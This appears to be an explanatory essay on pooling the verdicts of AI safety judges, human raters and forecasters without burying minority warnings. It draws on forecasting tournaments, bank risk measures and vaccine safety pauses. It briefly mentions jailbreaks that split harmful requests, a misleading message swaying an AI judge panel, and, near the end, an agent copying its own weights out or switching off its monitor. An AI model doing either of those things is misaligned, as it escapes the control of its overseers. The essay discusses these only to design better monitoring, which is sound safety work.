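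Fitting the weights requires examples of the harm. If one conversation in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 10,000 will include about one example. Weights fitted to that sample will mostly reflect more common harms, and a specialist that detects those poorly may end up with almost no weight. Testers can write more examples, but how well the weights work will then depend on how closely those examples resemble real cases.

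Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, chose separate weights for different harms with the help of a psychologist. They had three models judge 3,000 AI replies in test conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. This is the share of relevant replies that each judge scored as failures:

| Type of failure | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
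| Handling a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Encouraging dependence or crossing other boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In one test, a user was holding blades, and the assistant responded warmly but did not offer crisis resources or involve the parent who was present. Gemini rated the assistant's handling of the crisis 5 out of 5. The reply passed because the three judges' scores averaged above 3, and only scores below 2.5 counted as failures.

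For crisis handling, Keeman and Keeman reduced Gemini's weight to 10% and gave the other two judges 45% each, which cut the average error against the psychologist's ratings from 0.74 to 0.52 points. This is weak evidence, because it rests on about 11 replies and the psychologist had also helped design the test and guided the choice of weights. He tended to consider medical advice safe until it named a dose, so the weights for advice deliberately favour the stricter AI judges.

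Better weights still do not let one judge override the others. If GPT and Gemini both give a reply 5 for crisis handling, even a 0 from Claude leaves the weighted score at 2.75, which is a pass. To protect Claude's warning, the developer would need a separate trigger, such as a rule that sends a reply to a person whenever Claude scores it below 2.5.

The judges agreed much more about whether a crisis was present at all. The psychologist flagged 12 of 173 replies. Claude missed two of these and flagged 15 others, while GPT missed three and flagged five others. Using Claude's flags instead of GPT's to trigger a second review would catch one more crisis but add ten unnecessary reviews, which is probably worthwhile.

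### Split votes

Many research projects treat disagreement among judges as noise to remove. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) trained small, fast safety classifiers on about 563,000 prompts and responses labelled by seven automated judges. The judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. For one version of the training data, the researchers discarded every response that one to four judges called harmful, which removed 45.4% of the data.

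Their reason was that contested labels are often wrong, and a classifier learns less from wrong labels. They noted that the smaller classifier's combined score for catching harm and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.55 to 0.80 when tested only on examples with strong agreement. But removing the hardest examples from a test raises the score whatever the reason for the disagreement. The judges agreed least about attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and this classifier missed about half of the harmful cases of that kind.

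Dropping examples with split votes is especially damaging when one of the classifiers is a specialist. In the five-classifier example, only the specialist flags 73% of the harmful conversations, so a filter that discards conversations with a single flag would remove all of these from the training data. Keeping them with a majority label is even worse, because the new classifier then learns that they are safe.

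A technical fault can also change the label when no judge has changed its verdict. Jeon and colleagues leave out any judge that fails to return a verdict and label a response harmful if more than half of the remaining judges vote "harmful". If three of seven judges vote "harmful", they are a minority and the response is labelled safe. If two of the judges that would have voted "safe" fail, the same three votes are a majority of five and the response is labelled harmful.

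In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used three judges to test a patch that makes altered models refuse more harmful requests. If no label has the most votes, the largest judge decides, or the next largest if the largest gave no valid label. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 responses. Pairwise agreement rates imply that no two judges gave the same label on about 6% of responses, or roughly 17,000. The paper still reports almost no ties, because the fixed order has already settled them.

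The researchers had good reasons to prefer a majority vote. When a single judge decided, the patch's measured effect on safety sometimes changed from an improvement to a deterioration. They also tried accepting the desirable label if any judge gave it, so that one reassuring vote outweighed two warnings. For one family of models, this raised the measured improvement from 8.5 to 26.6 points. A fixed tie-break does little harm when comparing averages over thousands of prompts. In a deployed filter, though, it would let one judge decide some of the least certain cases, and a judge's size is poor evidence that it recognises a particular harm.

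A developer can instead send a case for a second review when the votes split. Disagreement takes no extra work to detect and often occurs on difficult cases. But it cannot reveal a harm that every source misses, and judges that share a bias will not split, as Hu and Qu found when one misleading message swayed a whole panel.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) proposes two rules for combining the verdicts of two AI agents that sort cases by severity. If the agents disagree, the system takes the more severe verdict. If both call a case normal but the probabilities behind their verdicts are uncertain, the system raises a safety flag. On the test data, this flag caught every dangerous case that both agents had called normal, but it meant that more than a fifth of the cases on which they agreed (5,590 of 25,642) needed another look.

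The second reviewers may also disagree with each other. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk reached only moderate agreement on 125 actions by AI agents. Sending every action to a reviewer who tires was also less safe than sending fewer.

### Whose harm a majority label hides

The labels used to train and test safety classifiers often come from people, and they are usually already the result of a majority vote. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings than usual to study what such a vote removes. One part of the dataset has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers excluded careless raters, 104 people in the United States remained, each of whom had rated every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems. If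 a person answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating of the conversation was "unsafe".

Even so, the majority often called a conversation safe when the company's safety experts called it unsafe. This happened in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts write the rating guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect their knowledge of the policy rather than harms that ordinary people overlooked. Either way, a classifier trained on the majority label would learn to treat about 105 conversations as safe that an expert had judged unsafe.

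A majority vote can also hide a harm that only one group recognises. The 104 raters included 23 Black people, about 22%. If all 23 called a conversation unsafe and everyone else called it safe, the majority label would be "safe". Most datasets use only three to five raters per item. If three raters were drawn at random from the same pool, there would be a 47% chance that none of them was Black, and only about a 12% chance that Black raters formed a majority.

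Real differences between groups are less clear-cut than in that extreme case. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics influenced ratings more than others, and that Latino raters agreed with one another more than members of other groups did. Because every rater judged every conversation, later researchers could use the data to test whether disagreements follow group lines, as *GRASP* (2023) does. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extends the approach to AI-generated images, with raters judging separately whether an image would harm them or other people. On bias, Black raters' judgments more closely matched those of raters applying the written policy. Latino raters disagreed more about explicit content. Raters could also explain their answers in their own words, so a developer can read why a minority objected.

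Not every minority rating reflects a different experience of harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts that three people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, acknowledges that one dissenting label may only mean that somebody misread the post. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's message when they should judge only the reply. The policy may be ambiguous, for example about quoting offensive language in a lesson. Or raters may understand the policy in the same way and still disagree about what is harmful. Better training can fix misunderstandings and clearer wording can fix ambiguity, but when raters' values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count. Taking a majority vote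 settles that question without anyone discussing it.

To tell these causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each rater's past labels to show which features of a text, such as a mention of weapons, make that person likely to call it unsafe. The models predicted AI raters' labels with over 80% accuracy. The researchers then applied the models to the DICES ratings to find misread instructions and differences between groups. Raters don't have to explain their labels, which saves time and avoids relying on reasons they may invent afterwards.

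A developer that keeps every rating could flag conversations that most members of any one group call unsafe. Small groups would often trigger this flag by chance. About a third of all ratings in this part of DICES were "unsafe". If every rater independently gave that answer a third of the time, at least seven of the 13 multiracial raters would do so on about 10% of conversations. It therefore makes sense to collect more ratings from the same group before changing a flagged conversation's label.

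## Combining forecasts without losing the tail

Developers can use labelled examples to adjust a classifier's weight, but no such examples exist for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. For these risks, they often ask a panel of forecasters to each give a probability. The organisers usually publish one pooled figure, and some pooling formulas produce a figure that doesn't reflect a worried minority's estimates at all.

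### Five ways to pool ten forecasts

Suppose ten people estimate the chance that somebody will use a new model to carry out a serious cyberattack within a year. Nine say 0.1% and one says 20%. The organisers have several formulas to choose from:

- A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, it is the ordinary mean.
- The median, with an even number of forecasts, is the average of the middle two.
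- A trimmed mean is the average of what remains after the organisers drop a fixed share of forecasts at each end, in this case the highest one and the lowest one.
- For the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back to a probability.
- Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1.

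| Formula | Nine at 0.1%, one at 20% | Nine at 0.1%, one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 0.007% | 0.012% |

The tenth forecaster has no effect on the median or the trimmed mean, and little on the geometric mean. The extremized figure is lower than any of the ten forecasts. It is also the only figure in the first column below 0.02%, the probability at which a $10,000 check became worthwhile in the earlier example.

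The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If nine people put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%, the mean is about 2.1%. That is the right estimate if one of the ten understands the danger correctly and nobody can tell which one, because each forecast then has a one-in-ten chance of being correct. If all ten are interpreting the same evidence with some random error, the 20% is probably a large error, and the median or geometric mean will be closer to the true risk.

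Extremizing is appropriate when people have different evidence pointing the same way. If three people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%, their combined evidence justifies about 93%. But the nine people at 0.1% may all be relying on one fact, such as the lack of a similar attack last year, and counting that fact nine times doesn't make it stronger evidence.

One overconfident optimist can also pull the geometric mean down a long way. If one of the nine said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.17% to 0.04%, while the mean would barely change. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero.

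The mean keeps more of the warning than the other formulas, but it doesn't show who gave the warning. Ten people who all said 2.1% would produce the same mean, with no lone forecaster to question.

### The case for discounting outliers

Some extreme forecasts are mistakes. If the tenth person meant 0.2% and typed 20%, the error raises the mean from 0.11% to 2.1%, but the median stays at 0.1%.

Tournaments also give good evidence for pooling forecasts selectively. In the geopolitical tournaments that the US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, the winning team gave its better forecasters more weight and extremized the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. A later tournament, on threats to humanity, brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical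 individual's, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored only 0.26 points per question below the humans, a gap that could easily be due to chance, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that 86% of the winning bots in one contest combined several forecasts. It also recommends recalibrating combined forecasts against past questions and capping them so that none gets too close to 0% or 100%. A cap limits how much a small probability can shrink when forecasts are extremized, or pushed towards 0% or 100%.

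Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, pool opinions on a much larger scale. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions from three markets and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. But the study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, reports that the forecasts were too high for military conflict and technology and too low for elections. Always siding with the more alarmed forecasters would therefore have made the conflict forecasts worse.

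### Accuracy scores and rare disasters

Most of this evidence comes from averaging a score over many questions, and for rare events the usual score barely penalizes large errors. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a panel answers 1,000 questions like the one about the cyberattack, and 20 of the events happen. A forecast of 0.1% on every question would score 0.0200, and a forecast of 2.1% on every question would score 0.0196. If only one event happened, the 0.1% forecast would score better, again by 0.0004.

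So a forecast 20 times too low and one 20 times too high both look like tiny errors of the same size, but their consequences can be very different. If a precaution is worth its cost above a probability of 1%, the panel with the low forecast would wrongly skip it and the panel with the high forecast would wrongly take it, and skipping it may do far more harm. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalises the low forecast about 2.4 times as much as the high one. That is an improvement, but the ratio comes from the formula and doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be.

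Finding out who was right also takes a long time. If each of 38 events has a 2% chance, there is a 46% chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1% for each will then score better than one who correctly said 2%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that accuracy tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and short-term events are unreliable proxies for the long-term outcome. Although a good average score is a reason to trust a panel's median on ordinary questions, it is a weak reason to ignore the panel's highest forecasts of a rare disaster.

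### The tournament and the gold medal

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly moved either side.

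By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 questions. Four of them were about how well AI would do on particular tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

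| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so this was closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a joint probability of about one in 32,000, and the experts' about one in 500. The experts were less wrong, but they also gave each outcome a probability below 50%.

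Over the full set of questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Giving more weight to whichever group expected faster progress would have improved the combined forecast on AI but worsened it on hydrogen.

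Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster who followed this rule would score well but never raise an alarm, which is the problem with judging alarms by average accuracy.

### Viruses and the newest panel

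In another study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments.

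Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but testing showed that it already had, so the 0.3% rested partly on a mistaken belief about what models could already do. Because the organisers had also asked the conditional question, a reader could replace the headline figure with 1.5% without surveying anyone again, which wouldn't have been possible if they had asked only for a single probability.

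The institute's newest expert panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025 and regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in its forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and a median alone conceals all of that disagreement. In the second survey, for example, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

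On at least one question, the panel's median also seems to have been too low. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed in May.

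The next survey, in May and June, covered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause one:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
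| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two columns separate disagreement about speed from disagreement about danger. Suppose rapid and slow progress are the only two scenarios, and two people accept the table's figures for 2050. One who is 90% sure of rapid progress should forecast 4.6%, while one who is 90% sure of slow progress should forecast 1.4%. Someone who forecasts 20% must believe something else as well, and the organisers should ask what it is. The written answers give a partial idea. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but some optimists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a catastrophe on this scale.

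The institute also runs a panel of four AI models, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In September, their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% for LEAP's experts. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The middle two must have averaged 6%, so the mean of all four was about 5.3%. Here the outlier was the lowest forecast, so the median gave a slightly higher estimate than the mean would have.

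Models may well be good at this. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Whether a catastrophe will happen in 2050 is far from a standard question, so models may not do as well on it.

### Could anyone have picked out the right minority?

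If organisers could tell beforehand which dissenters to believe, they could simply give them more weight. Expertise is an unreliable guide. It helped in the 2022 tournament's AI questions, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests on AI benchmarks in which experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Superforecasters also did better than specialists at predicting a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

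Past accuracy doesn't settle disagreements about long-term risks either. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about those risks were all close to zero.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Half of the respondents expected such machines by then, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The survey's median was very close on some benchmarks, such as 40% against an actual 40.7% on a test of very hard mathematics. It gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which OpenAI did.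 One such result doesn't prove that 30% was wrong, but even an unusually worried panel can have a median that understates a risk.

The reasons people gave were more informative than who they were. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking tasks, the median forecast was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI read the written explanations and suggests that some people guessed too low because they had not extended the existing trend, and some because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. An organiser could have spotted the first problem at the time by plotting the earlier scores. Forecasts that extend a trend can still be too low. Many people assumed that the combined revenue of three AI companies would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

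*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find a well-informed minority without using track records. The organisers ask everyone for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predict that 75% will. The method selects "no" because it gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%. That is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The method works because people who know about Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, while those who say Philadelphia rarely expect much disagreement. MIT reported that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across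 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) uses a formal model to explain why asking people how confident they are is not enough.

The organisers of the cyberattack panel could ask its ten members whether the risk is above 1%. If one says yes, and the members had predicted on average that 3% would, then "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it, whereas an average prediction of 15% would make it select "no". With so few people, the result depends on small differences in a guess that most of them have never had to make. Nearly every forecaster on AI risk also knows that some colleagues are very worried, so a worried minority is no surprise even when it is right.

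The method also works only if somebody already knows the answer. That may be the case when a model has a hidden fault and one tester has seen something the others haven't. But nobody in 2022 knew whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. At best, some people understood the trend better than others, and it is unclear whether they could also predict how many others would miss it.

Organisers who try the method have to separate what panelists think will happen from how they expect other panelists to answer. A question about future scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP in effect asked panelists to predict one another's answers, but the institute at first presented the results as probabilities. It corrected its report after a reader published a detailed account of the error, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*.

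So probably no one could have reliably identified in advance the minority that was right about AI, but its members' arguments could still have been recorded and tested against the next year's results.

### Losses beyond the cut-off

Banks have had a similar problem with summaries that leave out the extremes. For years, the standard measure of a bank's trading risk was value at risk, the loss that it should not exceed in a stated share of cases, such as 97.5%. Expected shortfall, by contrast, is the average loss in the remaining 2.5% of cases.

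Suppose a bank considers 1,000 equally likely outcomes for two portfolios. In 975 of them, each portfolio loses $10 million or less, with $10 million the largest of these losses. The remaining 25 are different:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 worst outcomes | All lose $12 million | 24 lose $12 million, one loses $1 billion |
| Value at risk (97.5%) | $10 million | $10 million |
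| Expected shortfall (97.5%) | $12 million | $51.5 million |

Value at risk is the same for both, and it would stay the same even if the worst loss were $100 billion. A trader with a limit on value at risk could therefore take on B's rare, enormous loss without appearing to add any risk.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its 2016 standard for trading risk. If losses follow the normal curve, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They differ when extreme losses are more common or larger than that curve predicts.

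The committee kept value at risk for testing banks' models against their actual results. Counting how often losses exceed a limit is easy, but checking the average size of very rare losses takes far more data. Expected shortfall also depends heavily on the estimate of the worst outcomes, which a bank knows least about. The $1 billion in portfolio B might really be $300 million or $3 billion.

A percentile can hide a panel's highest forecasts, just as it can hide a bank's worst losses. In the cyberattack example, nine of the ten forecasts are 0.1% or lower, so the panel's 90th percentile can be 0.1%, and an organiser could report that as the "upper range" without mentioning the 20% forecast. The average of the highest tenth is 20%, which makes the lone forecast visible. This average describes the spread of opinion, not the size of losses, and shouldn't be read as the probability of an attack.

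The wording of a question can also hide severity. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. An accident that kills 50 people and an epidemic that kills a million would both count. The institute uses several severity thresholds for its AI panel, which gives readers a rough idea of how the risk is divided between moderate and extreme harm.

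### Reporting the disagreement

A report can preserve the minority's warning without letting it set the pooled figure. It needs four entries, shown here with invented details for the cyberattack panel:

| Entry | Cyberattack panel |
|---|---|
| Pooled figure | Median 0.1%, mean 2.1%, from ten forecasters |
| Upper range | The highest tenth averages 20% (one person), and everyone else is at 0.1% |
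| The minority's reasons | In one tester's session, the model broke into a type of industrial controller that the standard tests don't cover |
| An event that would favour the minority | By 30 June, an outside team gets the model to take over a realistic test network without human help |

Giving both pooled figures matters because a large gap between them shows readers that somebody disagrees strongly. The organisers should name the formula before they see the forecasts, so that they can't pick whichever result they prefer.

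The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If each group counted as one forecaster, the mean would be about 10% and the geometric mean of odds about 1.7%, but neither group believed anything close to either figure. Instead of averaging their forecasts, the participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their views. Such events are hard to find because they have to be observable soon and both sides have to agree that they bear on the question.

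Concrete results may change people's minds when arguments do not. In the laboratory study, forecasts of biological risk converged after participants learned the trial's results, whereas months of debate in 2022 had changed little. But participants in the laboratory study also saw one another's forecasts, so they may have converged partly out of conformity.

To see how much an event should matter, the organisers can ask all ten forecasters for its probability. Suppose the lone forecaster gives a 40% chance that the outside team will succeed by 30 June, and the other nine give 5%. If the team succeeds, the lone forecaster's share of the weight should rise from 10% to

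(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 47%.

Even if nobody changes their forecast of an attack, the linear pool then rises from 2.1% to about 9.5%. If 30 June passes without a success, the lone forecaster's weight falls to about 7% and the pool to 1.4%. The fall is small because that forecaster thought failure by that date more likely than success. The organisers can record the event as a watch item with an owner and a review date, so somebody does the calculation when the date arrives.

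## Turning a single report into a trigger

A panel's organisers can choose in advance which event should make them reconsider a forecast, but incidents happen without warning. When a tester gets one alarming reply from a model, or a reviewer finds one disturbing conversation, somebody has to decide what to do before there is a second. Drug regulators face this decision every day, and they have settled which single reports to review and how strongly to respond.

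### Events that get a review after one report

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects reported by doctors, patients and drug companies. It took in nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Nobody can investigate that many, so software compares how often an event appears in reports about one medicine with how often it appears in reports about all the others. If 2% of the reports about a drug mention fainting, against 0.5% for other drugs, the ratio is 4. For most medicines, EMA's rule requires enough data to be fairly confident that the ratio is above 1 and at least five reports, so a single report can never meet it.

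EMA's guidance page *Signal management* describes a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. Regulators look at reports of them "irrespective of statistical criteria". The list has about 60 terms, such as sudden liver failure and aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. It leaves out conditions that many people get anyway. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that even the first report of one of these events is fairly likely to be right, because a medicine is usually the cause.

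Candore (2016), in *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, tested several triggers against side effects that EMA already knew about:

| Trigger for a review | Known side effects found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical rule (at least five reports) | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Designated medical event | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Death from an important medical event | 40.9% | 5.4% |

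The list was as precise as the statistical rule. It also caught problems the rule missed, since 14.2% of its flags were right among the combinations of drug and event that the rule did not flag. For deaths the figure was only 2.4%. People who take medicines are often ill, and some die of their illness, so a death, though serious, is not good evidence against the drug.

A severity override sends a report to review because of how bad the harm would be. Applying it to every grave event would mostly produce false alarms, so it works best for events that are both grave and hard to explain innocently.

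A place on the list doesn't guarantee a fast response. For signals published worldwide between 1986 and 2020, the median gap between the first report and publication was about nine years, whether or not the event is now on EMA's list. The data begin before EMA existed, so this is not a fair test of the list. But where the reports were detailed and complete, the gap was two or three years, which suggests that the quality of the first reports may matter more than their category.

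### Two vaccine pauses

In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 in the control group. Chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer still listed the condition on the package insert, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for surveillance after the launch, so intussusception was already close to being a watch item.

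By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published that month, worked out how many cases to expect by chance. Before the vaccine, infants in New York had developed the condition at a rate of 51 per 100,000 a year, and doctors had now given about 1.5 million doses. In the week after each dose, that comes to

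1,500,000 × (7/365) × 0.00051 ≈ 15 cases.

Only 12 of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose. A rule that compared the count with the expected number would not have been triggered.

CDC had other grounds for concern. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher. Thirteen of the 15 cases followed the first dose. Two other sets of records also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated children, although with so few cases the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota found a similar rate among recently vaccinated infants. None of the three sources was conclusive, but CDC considered their consistency a strong reason for concern.

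On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and more data were due within months, so a short delay would do little harm.

*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes two follow-up studies. In one, infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after a first dose as unvaccinated infants. In the other, they were 30 times as likely. That meant one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

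The withdrawal was a much bigger decision than the pause, and its merits depended on the country. Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year but some 600,000 children worldwide. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, one reason for dropping the vaccine was a belief that rehydration could prevent most severe complications in the United States. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* accepts the American decision but argues that the failure to test and use the vaccine in poorer countries may have led to millions of deaths. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a modelling study of 135 low- and middle-income countries, estimated that later vaccines would prevent 74,000 deaths from rotavirus and cause 201 from intussusception. These vaccines are safer than RotaShield, with one extra case of intussusception per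 46,000 vaccinated children, but the benefit would still have been large at several times that risk.

The second pause began with fewer reports. On 13 April 2021, CDC and FDA (2021) announced that they were reviewing six cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors had given more than 6.8 million doses, so this was less than one case per million. But all six patients had the clot together with low levels of platelets, which help blood to clot, and this combination is very unusual. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement Recommending Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine Pause*, HSToday's reprint of the announcement, reports that all six were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began six to 13 days after vaccination. Doctors also needed to know that this clot requires different treatment from an ordinary one, so the announcement was useful even before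 anyone knew the cause. Two other vaccines were available during the pause.

The agencies lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning. By then they had identified 15 cases. The count later reached 60, nine of them fatal, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take a different one.

Many people feared that a public pause would damage confidence in vaccination. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large online surveys of American adults. About two-thirds of respondents knew of the pause. Among unvaccinated people, hesitancy was rising before the pause, kept rising during it and then levelled off. Some people became less willing to be vaccinated, but they tended to be wary of every vaccine, and the researchers thought the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier. The surveys can't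 show how many more people would have accepted a vaccine without the pause, or what would have happened to trust if the agencies had said nothing and the cases had come out later.

### One failure in 1,000 trials

AI developers often summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to do something it should refuse. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on each of two models. Model A fails 30 times, each time by writing an insult. Model B fails once, by giving complete instructions for a nerve agent. The rates are 3% and 0.1%, so B looks 30 times safer.

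Under a severity override, a chemist would read B's reply whatever the average was. The drug regulators' experience suggests that good candidates for trigger events include instructions that an expert believes would work, an agent copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server, and an agent switching off the software that monitors it. Sending every mention of a weapon to a specialist would be too broad, as flagging every death would be in drug monitoring.

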